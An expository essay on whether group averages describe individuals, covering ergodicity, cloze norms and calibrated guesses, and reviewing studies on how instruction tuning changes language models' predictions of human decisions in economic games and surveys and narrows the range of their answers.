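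Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued in 2004 that individual animals typically begin responding abruptly, and that the familiar gradual learning curve comes from averaging across animals. Harris applied their method to rats learning to approach a food tray and found that the rats often started late but then improved fairly gradually. A model in which learning grows smoothly but produces no response until it passes a threshold fitted each rat equally well. A sudden change in one animal's behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the learning was sudden.

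### When a group result holds for one person

Experienced typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, so across people, faster typing goes with fewer mistakes. But any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) takes this example from Ellen Hamaker. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* describes the same reversal for speed and accuracy in general, and points out that the two correlations are relevant to different questions. An employer choosing between applicants needs the correlation across people, while a typist deciding whether to hurry needs the one within a person.

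Molenaar made the general case in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), using the psychologist Raymond Cattell's idea of a box of data whose three sides are persons, variables and occasions. Most studies take a slice across many people on one occasion. A study of one person over time takes a slice at right angles to that one, and the two slices may not have the same structure.

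Results for a group apply to its individual members if the process is *ergodic*. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, restates the two conditions for normally distributed measurements. First, the process must be stable over time, with a constant mean and no cycles, and the link between two moments may depend only on how far apart they are. Second, every person must follow exactly the same model. Learning breaks the first condition by definition. If either condition fails, Molenaar says, there is no lawful relation between group and individual results.

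Adolf and Fried argue in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that that claim is too strong. Processes can be more or less ergodic, and researchers can often account for whatever makes people differ. For instance, fast typists are more accurate largely because they have practised more, so a researcher can compare typists with equal practice. Random assignment does something similar in experiments, and lets researchers interpret a treatment's effect as the effect on an average person, provided that the effect is stable over time.

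An average can still be misleading about individuals. If a leaflet raises average support for closing a city centre to cars by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, it may have moved everyone slightly, or it may have moved one resident in ten from 1 to 5 and left the others unchanged.

Fisher and colleagues used six existing datasets to measure how far individuals depart from the group. In one, 78 people, 43 of them with an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. The researchers correlated the ratings across people at a single moment, and then across moments for each person separately.

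| Pair of ratings | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation of within-person correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoiding activities | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The correlations across people were much higher than those within a person. The last column matters more for predicting an individual. If everyone had the same underlying correlation, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.07 or 0.08 with about 130 ratings per person, so most of the variation reflects real differences between people. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that the correlation between fear and avoidance was negative for a few participants, meaning that they tended to avoid things less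 when they were more afraid.

Other results in the paper are weaker than they look. The group and individual means agreed for 14 of 15 variables, but both came from largely the same ratings, so averaging them by person or by occasion was bound to give nearly the same answer. The paper also reports that standard deviations were 3.8 to 13.2 times larger for individuals than for groups. For loss of pleasure, rated from 0 to 100, they were 20.00 for individuals and 2.34 for groups. People in a group that includes both patients and healthy people cannot differ by only two or three points. The smaller figure is about how much a 78-person average would be expected to vary from one occasion to the next, since 20 divided by the square root of 78 is 2.26. Hamaker and Ryan objected in 2019 that a standard error of this kind does not measure individual differences. *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan*, by Fisher,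 Jeronimus and Medaglia (2019), has the subtitle "Within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates", which is a fair description of the smaller figure.

Averages can also hide differences in simple laboratory tasks. Rahman (2025), in *Beyond Group Means and Into the World of Individuals*, reanalysed data from ten people who each searched 4,000 displays for a red bar among green ones. In such experiments, people are usually slower on average when there are more bars and when the red one is missing. Six of the ten showed little or no sign of either effect, and the other four were affected only by the missing bar. The number of bars may have made little difference because a single red bar is easy to spot among any number of green ones. The effect of the missing bar is therefore the better example of what averaging hides, because the mean over all ten people would show a moderate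 slowdown that fits neither group.

### What cloze norms leave open

Psychologists who study language often measure how predictable a word is by asking people to complete sentences such as "She had toast with butter and ___". They then publish tables, called *cloze norms*, showing the share of people who gave each word. Each person normally completes each sentence once.

Suppose 70% of participants write "jam" and 30% write "honey". Perhaps 70% of people would always write "jam" and the rest would always write "honey", or perhaps each person has a 70% chance of writing "jam" and a 30% chance of writing "honey". Any mixture of inclinations that averages 70% for "jam" would give the same percentages. A larger sample wouldn't help to distinguish between them, because it would only estimate the 70% more precisely.

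A second answer from each person would help. Let p be a person's probability of writing "jam". The share of people who write it both times is the average of p², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of p:

E[p²] = 0.7² + Var(p)

If everyone is equally inclined to write "jam", the variance is 0 and 49% write it twice. If each person is sure of their answer, the variance is 0.21 and 70% write it twice. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, so the researcher has to ask again much later or find another way to measure each person's expectations.

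The difference matters because psychologists use cloze norms to predict how readers react. A common measure of surprise at a word is −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability. This is also the log loss used to train language models. If every reader gives "jam" a probability of 70%, the word produces 0.51 bits of surprise. Suppose instead that 70% of readers give it 95% and the others give it about 12%. The norm is still 70%, but the average surprise nearly doubles, to 0.98 bits, and almost all of it comes from the second group. A psychologist who used only the norm would overestimate how much the word slows most readers down and underestimate it for the rest.

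A separate problem is whose answers go into the norms. McMurray, Baxelbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding language processing in variable populations on their own terms*, complain that classic research on language concentrates on a "modal" listener, a young adult who hears normally, speaks one language and has no neurological or developmental condition. Applied research then describes everyone else by how far they depart from this listener. They would rather treat the way children, older people, users of cochlear implants and other groups each recognise words as a solution worth studying in its own right.

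"Modal" should mean most common, but most adults are not young, and many people speak more than one language. The modal listener is therefore partly an ideal, much as people's idea of what is normal lies between the average and the ideal. This bias comes from the choice of whom to test, so publishing every participant's answers separately would not remove it.

### Why best guesses vary less than people

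Averages also enter when a model predicts people one at a time, because the best single guess about a person is the average of what such a person might say. Let Y be the real answers and G the guesses, with standard deviations s(Y) and s(G) and a correlation of r. Call the guesses *calibrated* if they are right on average at every value, so that the people for whom the guess is 4 have real answers that average 4. The errors, Y − G, are then unrelated to the guesses, and the covariance of G and Y is simply the variance of G. Therefore

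r = s(G)² / [s(G) × s(Y)] = s(G) / s(Y)

or, rearranged, s(G) = r × s(Y). Calibrated guesses that correlate 0.6 with the answers have 60% of their standard deviation. They can vary as much as the answers only if they are perfect.

The drivers and cyclists in the survey about the city centre had mean answers of 2.6 and 3.4. For someone who knows only which group each resident belongs to, these two means are the guesses with the smallest average squared error. The guesses have a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 1.79 for the real answers, and their correlation with the real answers is 0.22. No resident gets a guess of 1 or 5, although 80% of residents gave one of those answers.

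The guesser could instead draw each driver's answer at random from the drivers' real distribution, and do the same for cyclists. That would restore the full spread, but the correlation with the residents' own answers would fall from r to r², here from 0.22 to 0.05, and the average squared error would double from 3.04 to 6.08. A researcher therefore has to choose between predictions that are as close as possible to each person's answer and predictions that are distributed like the population's answers. Averaging fifty sampled answers for each persona gives something close to the best guess again, and the spread shrinks.

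So guesses that vary less than people do are evidence that a model underestimates how much people differ only if they vary less than r times as much. Guesses can also vary too much. GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments had roughly double the spread of the real effects, whereas calibrated predictions with the same correlation of 0.85 would have had 85% of it.

### Texts in place of participants

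Training a language model is somewhat like collecting a cloze norm, since the training text usually contains only one continuation of each passage. If the model then gives "jam" a probability of 70% and "honey" 30%, the prediction alone is as ambiguous as the published table.

Models differ from published norms once there is more text. A norm can't show what the people who wrote "jam" would write next, but a model can use context to tell speakers apart. As with the choice between "soda" and "pop", a researcher can add a first breakfast at which the woman chose jam, and see whether the probability of "jam" rises at the second. If it does, the model may be treating people as divided into those who tend to choose jam and those who don't, though it may also just be repeating a recent word. To check, the researcher can have somebody else choose jam at the first breakfast. If the probability rises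 just as much, the rise is not evidence that the model is tracking the woman's preference.

The other difference makes texts less informative than a good experiment. In Molenaar's box, every measurement belongs to a known person on a known occasion. A web page may have three authors and an editor, and one prolific reviewer may have written thousands of pages under several names. Training keeps the words of one passage together, but seldom includes information that two passages written ten years apart came from the same person. Diaries and long-running blogs are exceptions, but most text resembles a cross-section of many people, with a few moments from each.

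If the 100 personas in a silicon sample have different typing speeds and each estimates how many mistakes they make, their answers can at best reproduce the correlation between speed and mistakes across people. A model that matches this correlation may also predict what happens when one person hurries, because people have written a lot about haste and mistakes, but the match is no evidence that it will.

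### One model as one participant

Psychologists rarely draw conclusions about people from a single participant, yet many studies of language models test one network. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) argue in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* that this is a mistake, because a single model might be an outlier or show behaviour that would vanish after a slight change to the network.

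They made each simulated participant by randomly switching off about a tenth of a model's units and keeping the same units off throughout the experiment. Fifty such copies made a population. They did this with nine small models, the largest with 355 million parameters, and repeated two earlier studies. One was about typicality, people's tendency to agree that a sparrow is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The other was about structural priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered.

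The models tended to give a category's name a higher probability after a typical member, but the correlation was weaker in the populations than in the intact models. Structural priming was mostly absent. Roberts and colleagues conclude that testing single models tends to overstate how much networks behave like people. In models that fill in a missing word anywhere in a sentence, the copies disagreed more about untypical examples, which fits people's greater certainty about typical ones. In GPT-2 and its relatives, which predict from left to right as today's chatbots do, the copies disagreed more about typical examples. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this may be because people seldom bother to write that a sparrow is a bird.

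Comparing the copies is a sensible way to check whether a result is fragile, but the copies are not a sample of speakers. All fifty were trained on the same text and differ only in which units are missing. Roberts and colleagues do not claim that the copies resemble a group of people. On the population view, each intact model already represents the variety among speakers, so all fifty copies could give "jam" the same 70% probability even if the speakers were deeply divided.

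The number of participants in a study therefore depends on what the study claims. For a claim about GPT-4, one model is enough, and the sample that matters is the set of questions or wordings, since the result might not hold for other questions or wordings. For a claim about people, the model provides one estimate, however many times a researcher queries it, and only human answers can show how far off that estimate is. For a claim about language models in general, the models are the participants, and they are seldom independent. Most of the nine models that Roberts and colleagues tested belong to three families and learned from overlapping collections of books and web pages, so they provide less evidence than nine unrelated models would.

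## Whether fine-tuning replaces observed behaviour with approved behaviour

If post-training replaces real speakers with idealised ones, it should reduce a model's accuracy most where people behave least ideally. A base model should then predict bluffs and grudges better than its instruction-tuned version does, but not sensible choices. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this by comparing how well 120 pairs of openly available models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated economic games. Each pair consisted of a base model and an instruction-tuned version from the same developer.

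### Predicting moves in a game

In the bargaining game, Alice and Bob have to divide a sum of money, say $100. Alice proposes a split, sometimes with a message, and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, he makes the next proposal, but the money loses value every round. If they never agree, both get nothing.

Suppose the money loses 10% of its value each round and the game has no fixed end. Under the standard solution, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, Alice makes the first offer, keeping $52.63, and Bob accepts the remaining $47.37. If Bob refused, he could get $52.63 a round later, but that is worth only $47.37 to him now (0.9 × $52.63). A real person in Bob's position might still turn down $48 because Alice's previous offer was insulting.

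For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules, the exchange so far and an unfinished line whose next word would be the decision. They rescaled the model's token probabilities for "accept" and "reject" to add up to 1, and used the first as the predicted chance of acceptance. Each model's score was the correlation between these predictions and the real decisions, with acceptances coded as 1 and rejections as 0. The model with the higher score won the comparison.

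In the persuasion game, a buyer decides up to 20 times whether to trust a seller's description of a product. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to trade with someone else. The repeated matrix games were the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma, each played for ten rounds. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

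The researchers added two datasets without any repeated play, one of 2,416 one-shot matrix games and one of 1,001 choices between lotteries.

| Decisions | Base model better | Instruction-tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
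| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons on whole games. Instruction-tuned models won by 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries. They were also ahead in the first round of the longer games, though chance could easily have produced their small leads in persuasion and negotiation.

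### Two kinds of approval

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict the behaviour people endorse. This improves predictions of simple choices, where people mostly do what theory recommends, but worsens predictions once players have interacted long enough to provoke each other.

They connect this with a known result about preference training. Developers usually reward a model for replies that graders like and penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. In theory, the model that best balances the two gives an answer x the probability

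new(x) ∝ old(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

r(x) is the graders' score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has the same form as the one that fitted the first numbers that came to people's minds, with r/β replacing an amount's value. Suppose a base model gives acceptance a probability of 40% and rejection 60%, and the graders' preference for acceptance triples its weight. The probability of acceptance then rises to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. This example assumes that graders' scores favour acceptance, though graders seldom see moves in bargaining games.

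"Normative" also covers two ideals here, cooperation and rationality. Shapira and colleagues describe the replies that graders approve of as cooperative and fair. But in their one-shot games, instruction-tuned models' predictions correlated more strongly with the *Nash equilibrium* than base models' did (0.41 versus 0.28 on average). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player could gain by changing alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, which is rational but not cooperative. Because the averages pool 12 types of game, we can't tell from them which ideal a model follows when the two conflict.

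Models tend to be generous when they make the choices themselves. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) found that off-the-shelf models cooperate too much in standard economic games and respond little to incentives. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models were more altruistic than human participants in social dilemmas. But a generous player can still predict that others will be selfish, so neither result settles what models expect of people.

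### Formats, filters and opponents

Instruction-tuned models normally read their input in a chat format, which marks whose turn it is. In the main comparison, they received this format while the base models received plain text. The base models led by 9.7:1 in that comparison, by 5.0:1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3:1 when both received the chat format. The format may therefore account for some of the lead, but not most of it.

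The wording of the prompt mattered less. Across ten versions of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. The instruction-tuned models did not catch up when asked to predict what a participant had decided, or when told to maximise personal gain. The second result casts some doubt on the idea that they expect too much fairness. An instruction to be selfish should have offset that expectation, unless post-training has also made them bad at playing selfish people.

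Two filters reduced the 480 comparisons to 235. One removed a pair if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the decision words, and the other removed a pair if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Without the filters, base models still won, but by 380 to 100. The persuasion result is the most fragile, because only 36 of 120 pairs passed the filters, and under two looser settings the base models led by 40 to 28 and 39 to 28, which could be chance. The comparisons also overlap, as 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models, so the paper's probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a chance result is far too low. None of the 23 model families consistently showed the opposite pattern, which is more reassuring.

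The human players' opponents were language models. Nobody told the participants this in three of the games, and in the matrix games they knew only that it was possible. Both models in a pair read the same transcripts, so the use of model opponents can't easily explain why one predicted better. But a polite model probably provokes fewer grudges than a person would, so the size of the better predictor's lead might differ in games between people.

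### What a correlation leaves out

A more serious limitation is that the score is a correlation, which can be high even when the predicted numbers are wrong, as with GPT-4's exaggerated predictions for survey experiments. If post-training added ten percentage points to every predicted chance of acceptance, the model's predictions would overstate how agreeable people are, but its score would not change. Tripling the predicted odds of acceptance for every offer would keep the offers in the same order and usually lower the score only slightly. The study therefore can't detect the simplest kind of idealisation, a constant bias towards the approved answer.

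What it did find is stranger. In bargaining, Meta's Llama-3-70B had a correlation of 0.35 as a base model and −0.36 after post-training, so the instruction-tuned version gave higher chances of acceptance to the offers that people tended to refuse. Fair players and rational players both accept good offers more readily than bad ones, so neither ideal explains a negative correlation. (The base model's 0.35 is better than it looks. If people's true chances of accepting were spread evenly between 20% and 80%, even a perfect forecast of those chances would correlate with their yes-or-no decisions at only 0.35.)

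### Textbook games and lotteries

Shapira and colleagues note that the reversal on one-shot games might also occur because these games are textbook material. Both models in a pair learned from the textbooks, so this explains the instruction-tuned model's win only if post-training also makes models rely more on textbook solutions. That is plausible, because post-training often includes many problems with a correct answer, but the model would then be predicting the correct move rather than the one people approve of. The explanation fits the first round of bargaining less well. Instruction-tuned models still won there by 61 to 32, even though offers that come with messages, in a game that may last many rounds, look much less like a textbook exercise.

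The paper counts 71 valid pairs for the one-shot games, but in its list of scores for every model, no correlation with human choices in these games is higher than 0.16, so none of the pairs would have passed the 0.3 filter. The researchers presented each game twice with the rows swapped, and perhaps only one set of figures accounts for that, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The lotteries are better evidence, because the listed correlations are substantial. One example offers a choice between a 60% chance of $10, with $2 otherwise, and an 80% chance of $7, with $1 otherwise. The first is worth $6.80 on average and the second $5.80. Instruction-tuned models predict such choices well, which is compatible with Ryan Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that models overestimate how rational people are. A model that predicts 95% of people will choose the better lottery when only 70%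 do is making that mistake, but it can still rank the problems correctly and get a high correlation.

The advantage on lotteries also depends on the models. Google's Gemma-7B improved from 0.12 to 0.61 with post-training, which suggests that the base model could barely do the task in this form. Most of the larger Qwen base models already scored 0.7 or more. Among the 16 Qwen pairs with at least seven billion parameters, the base model scored higher in 12 and the instruction-tuned model in two. So part of the reversal may occur because post-training helps weaker models handle the question, which has nothing to do with norms.

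### Earlier moves as clues

The base models' lead in long games may not depend on norms either. From the second round on, the prompt usually contains the player's own earlier decisions. If Bob has refused three decent offers, a base model can use those refusals as evidence that he is stubborn, just as one "soda" makes another more likely. An instruction-tuned model may instead respond to each decision as a new question that needs a good answer. The base model would then do better from the second round on, however well or badly the players behaved. Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt without the earlier dialogue, which could have tested this, but it left at most five valid pairs.

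*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants, and each transcript includes everything the participant did earlier in the session. Post-training made models worse at predicting people's responses in every domain, including risky choice, which covers lotteries, so the reversal did not appear when the models could see earlier choices.

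The two studies also differ in how they score predictions. Binz and colleagues used log loss, which penalises overconfidence. Overconfidence can't be the only cause of their result, because the post-trained models' most probable answers also matched people's answers less often. The average effect of instruction tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

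Further training does not always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's recorded responses in some of the same experiments, became better at predicting how people respond, even in new tasks.

### Measuring the lean itself

A model's predictions can be less accurate without being more flattering. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that base models answering as survey respondents matched Americans' economic opinions better than instruction-tuned models did, but it attributes the gap to the instruction-tuned models' repetitive answers. To test for a lean towards approval, researchers have to decide which answers count as approved and check whether models overpredict them.

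Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with 406 questions, most of them from large social surveys. They ordered each question's N options from least to most benevolent and calculated

lean = Σ (i/N) × [model's share for option i − human share for option i]

A positive result means that the model's answers are more benevolent than people's. The survey about closing the city centre to cars has five options, so N is 5. The 22/18/60 split over answers 1, 3 and 5 leans towards approval and would score 0.15 against the real 40/20/40.

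Every model that Li and colleagues list, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, leaned towards socially desirable answers when playing real respondents, and all but one leaned towards answers that avoid harm. These leans averaged about 0.06 and 0.07, or roughly a third of a step on a five-point scale. The average was close to zero on the other four kinds of question, such as those about optimism that people are fair. The lean is therefore moderate, and it is weak on fairness, the value that matters most in bargaining. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports a similar average lean for three models on questions from a US election survey.

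The lean also depended on the task. It was largest when a model answered for itself, smaller when it played a respondent, and smallest when it predicted what the respondent would choose. Giving personas antisocial and selfish attitudes made some answers less benevolent. But in the three models tested, these attitudes did not push answers below the human average on social desirability, helping others or avoiding harm. This may be why telling models to play selfishly had so little effect in the bargaining game.

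These comparisons probably understate how far the models are from real conduct, because people also make themselves look better in surveys. For example, someone who claims to have voted but did not vote counts as a voter in the human answers.

Li and colleagues attribute the lean to post-training after comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. Instruction tuning increased the lean at four of five model sizes and slightly reduced it at the other. This evidence is weaker than it seems because a model's score could rise merely because it has learned to answer the question. For example, if people's mean answer is 4 on a five-point scale where 5 is the most benevolent, a model that spreads its answers evenly has a mean of 3 and scores −0.2. Learning to answer the question can raise that score to the human level, but it can't explain why large instruction-tuned models exceed it.

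The proposed correction can also distort accurate predictions. It divides the probabilities a model gives for a persona by those it gives for an unspecified respondent, after raising the latter to a power between 0 and 1. A power of about 0.5 removed most of the lean. But suppose that 90% of people really do choose the benevolent answer, and the model correctly predicts this both for the persona and for the unspecified respondent. A power of 0.5 would change the prediction for the persona from 90/10 to 75/25. Researchers need human answers both to find the right power and to tell a lean from a real consensus.

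### When the direction stays the same

Other studies have tracked the opinions that models express during training, rather than their predictions of other people's opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on different sets of example conversations. On immigration, one set raised the share of neutral replies from a small Llama model by 38 percentage points. The other barely changed that share but raised the share of supportive replies by 15 points, so the direction of the shift depended on the examples.

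Preference training usually changed the models' positions less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets tend to express almost the same values. In the formula for preference training, r(x) then hardly differs between opinions, so training has little effect on which one the model favours. But two of the three training methods they tested raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points.

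*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo 3, a model with publicly released training data, on eight policy issues. The base model already tended to favour left-leaning positions, such as more social welfare and environmental protection, and post-training changed the strength of its positions but not their direction. Even the change in strength is uncertain, because base models often fail to follow instructions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) notes that the resulting noise can make their political leanings look weaker than they are.

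A model's political leaning can also grow stronger after post-training without anyone having approved of it. Ceron and colleagues counted 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's main pretraining data, but 6.3 in the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, so the model may be reproducing the proportions of a more one-sided text.

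## How fine-tuning narrows the range of answers, and what the model still knows

Post-training can leave a model's most likely answer unchanged while making other answers much less likely. If the probability of "support" rises from 60% to 99%, it is still the most likely answer, but the predicted share of people who answer differently falls from 40% to 1%.

### Covering a population or settling on one answer

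The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which pretraining minimises, changes when the two distributions swap places. With q(x) for the share of people who give answer x and p(x) for the model's probability, the two versions are

D(q, p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

D(p, q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Suppose residents split 40/20/40 over the answers 1, 3 and 5 to the question about closing the city centre to cars, and a model always answers 5. D(q, p) is then infinite, because the model gives no probability to answers that 60% of residents chose. Researchers call this measure *mass-covering*, since a model can keep it low only by giving some probability to every common answer. D(p, q) is only log₂ (1/0.4), or 1.32 bits, because answers the model never gives drop out of the sum. Researchers call it *mode-seeking*, since a model can keep it fairly low by concentrating its probability on a single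 peak, or mode.

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) use this contrast to explain why instruction-tuned models lose variety. Pretraining minimises the mass-covering version, while preference training minimises the mode-seeking one. The target in preference training is the model's earlier distribution, reweighted by graders' scores.

The difference between the two versions matters less than how widely the target spreads probability across the answers. Both versions reach zero when the model matches its target exactly, so a model flexible enough to do that ends up with the same distribution under either. Suppose graders score the answers 1, 3 and 5 at 0, 0.5 and 1, and β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old model. With β at 1, the target is the 22/18/60 split that leans moderately towards approval. With β at 0.25, it is 2/6/92, and at 0.1 more than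 99% of the probability is on 5. Without any penalty, the model with the best score always answers 5, even if graders prefer that answer only slightly.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same mass-covering loss as pretraining, so if it narrows a model's answers, the likely cause is the examples it uses. The example conversations usually contain one good reply to each request, so even a model that matched their distribution perfectly would give less varied answers than one that had learned from the whole web.

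### Where instruction tuning helps and where it hurts

SimBench combines 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and gambles. Hu and colleagues described the people who had answered to each of 45 models and compared the model's distribution, Q, with the real one, P. The score also uses U, an even split over the options:

score = 100 × [1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)]

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. In the city survey, an even split over five answers is 0.4 from the real distribution. The 22/18/60 split, at a distance of 0.2, would score 50, and an idealised speaker who always says 5 would score −50. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because a question on which people split evenly would put a zero under the line.)

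Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the best score, 40.80. Ten models did worse than an even split. Letting Claude reason before it answered lowered its score slightly, to 39.46. The top models did best on ordinary opinion surveys, and often scored below zero on questions about manipulating others, conspiracy theories and which jokes are funny.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured as entropy divided by its maximum. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people nearly all agreed, made no difference at about 0.8 on this measure, and lowered the score on the most divided questions. The correlation between disagreement and the gain from tuning was −0.94, but it was calculated from averages for groups of questions, so it could be that strong even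 if tuning had very uneven effects on individual questions.

Part of the pattern may also come from the scoring. Suppose people split 90/10 on half of a dataset's questions and 50/50 on the rest. An even split is 0.4 away from the real answers on the consensus questions and 0 away on the divided ones, which averages 0.2. A base model that always answers 50/50 therefore scores −100 on consensus questions and +100 on divided ones. A tuned model that always gives one answer 80%, and picks the majority's answer where there is one, scores +50 and −50. Tuning has gained 150 points on consensus questions and lost 150 on divided ones, although the base model had no information about anyone's opinions. The best real base model scored only 15.90, so there is a serious possibility that the scoring explains at least some of the effect.

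Hu and colleagues also measured the two types of model differently, taking token probabilities from base models and asking tuned models to state a distribution. They did this because every tuned model they checked scored much lower, often far below zero, when they used its token probabilities. A researcher choosing between two models needs this comparison because it shows each at its best, but it doesn't isolate how fine-tuning changed a model's token probabilities.

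The same problem affects Hu and colleagues' mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect between possible causes. It attributes a loss of 1.74 points to the lower entropy of tuned models' answers and a gain of 6.46 points to everything else, for a net gain of 4.72. They think the 6.46-point gain probably comes from following instructions better, but it must also include any benefit of switching to stated distributions. The estimates also assume that nothing else affects both entropy and accuracy, though knowing more about a topic could easily affect both.

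Scores fell when the prompt named a group. Five top models lost an average of 1.2 points when it named a gender, 5.0 when it named a political affiliation or ideology, and 9.9 when it specified how religious people were. Hu and colleagues chose questions that groups answer most differently, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller.

### Newer models

In November 2026, *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) still gave 40.80 as SimBench's best result. The strongest current models have taken a similar test with a different score. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked 16 models to predict the answers to 961 questions from seven survey programmes, six of which also supply questions to SimBench. They express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate:

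respondents = V / G

G is the model's average squared error, summed over the options. V is the average variance of one person's answer, which for a 60/40 question is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as accurate as a survey of 23 respondents, and GPT-6 Astra's were as accurate as a survey of 21. On a 60/40 question, a sample of 23 people would typically be wrong by about ten percentage points. Predicting an even split was as accurate as surveying 4 respondents. Using another population's real answers to the same question was as accurate as surveying 10, which was better than any of the five open models.

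Bang and colleagues also used 250 questions from polls conducted after every model's training had ended. On these, the models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents, so they cannot simply have memorised published results. Most of these polls came from the United States and western Europe, where all the models do better, so the higher figures don't mean that models are better at predicting new polls. On the older surveys, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

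Newer models still give too narrow a range when researchers ask for one person's answer at a time. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had models predict individual people's moves in economic games, survey answers and traits, then pooled the predictions. Of the seven models compared in detail, Claude Opus 5 had the most accurate averages, but the standard deviation of its predictions was only 53% of the human one. The figure was between 54% and 70% for other general models, and 93% for Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments. Best guesses should vary less than people do, and no model got more than 32.4% of survey answers right from demographics alone. Predictions with half the human spread may therefore be reasonable as guesses, but they are too narrow as a sample of the population.

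### Which stage does the narrowing

Two studies measured the same sequence of post-training stages but disagree about which stage reduces the variety of answers. Jang and colleagues gave each version of OLMo-2 five distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 split, and asked for one random draw in each of 200 calls. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) studied Tulu 3, which is built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. Ziaei had each version answer six World Values Survey questions as respondents from 12 countries, then divided the standard deviation of its answers by that of the real respondents' answers.

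| Version | OLMo-2: distance from target | Tulu 3: spread relative to people | Tulu 3: answers matching the respondent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 0.411 | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 | 0.60 | 50.6% |

In OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced the spread of answers by about the same amount, and the last stage reduced it a little further. In Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning removed half of the spread with almost no gain in accuracy, and preference training restored a little of the spread.

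The measures differ so much that both results could hold for the same model. Jang and colleagues measured how much the answers vary when one prompt is repeated. Ziaei ran the models at temperature 0, which always returns the most likely answer, so the spread comes only from differences between personas. A model could keep a wide distribution for every persona and still show no spread in this test, if the same answer was most likely for all of them. The Tulu 3 base model's answers also varied more than people's, so supervised fine-tuning removed some excess as well as some real variety. Overall, it still made the match with people's answers worse, as the average distance the model's answers would have to move to match people's rose from 0.52 to 0.71 scale points.

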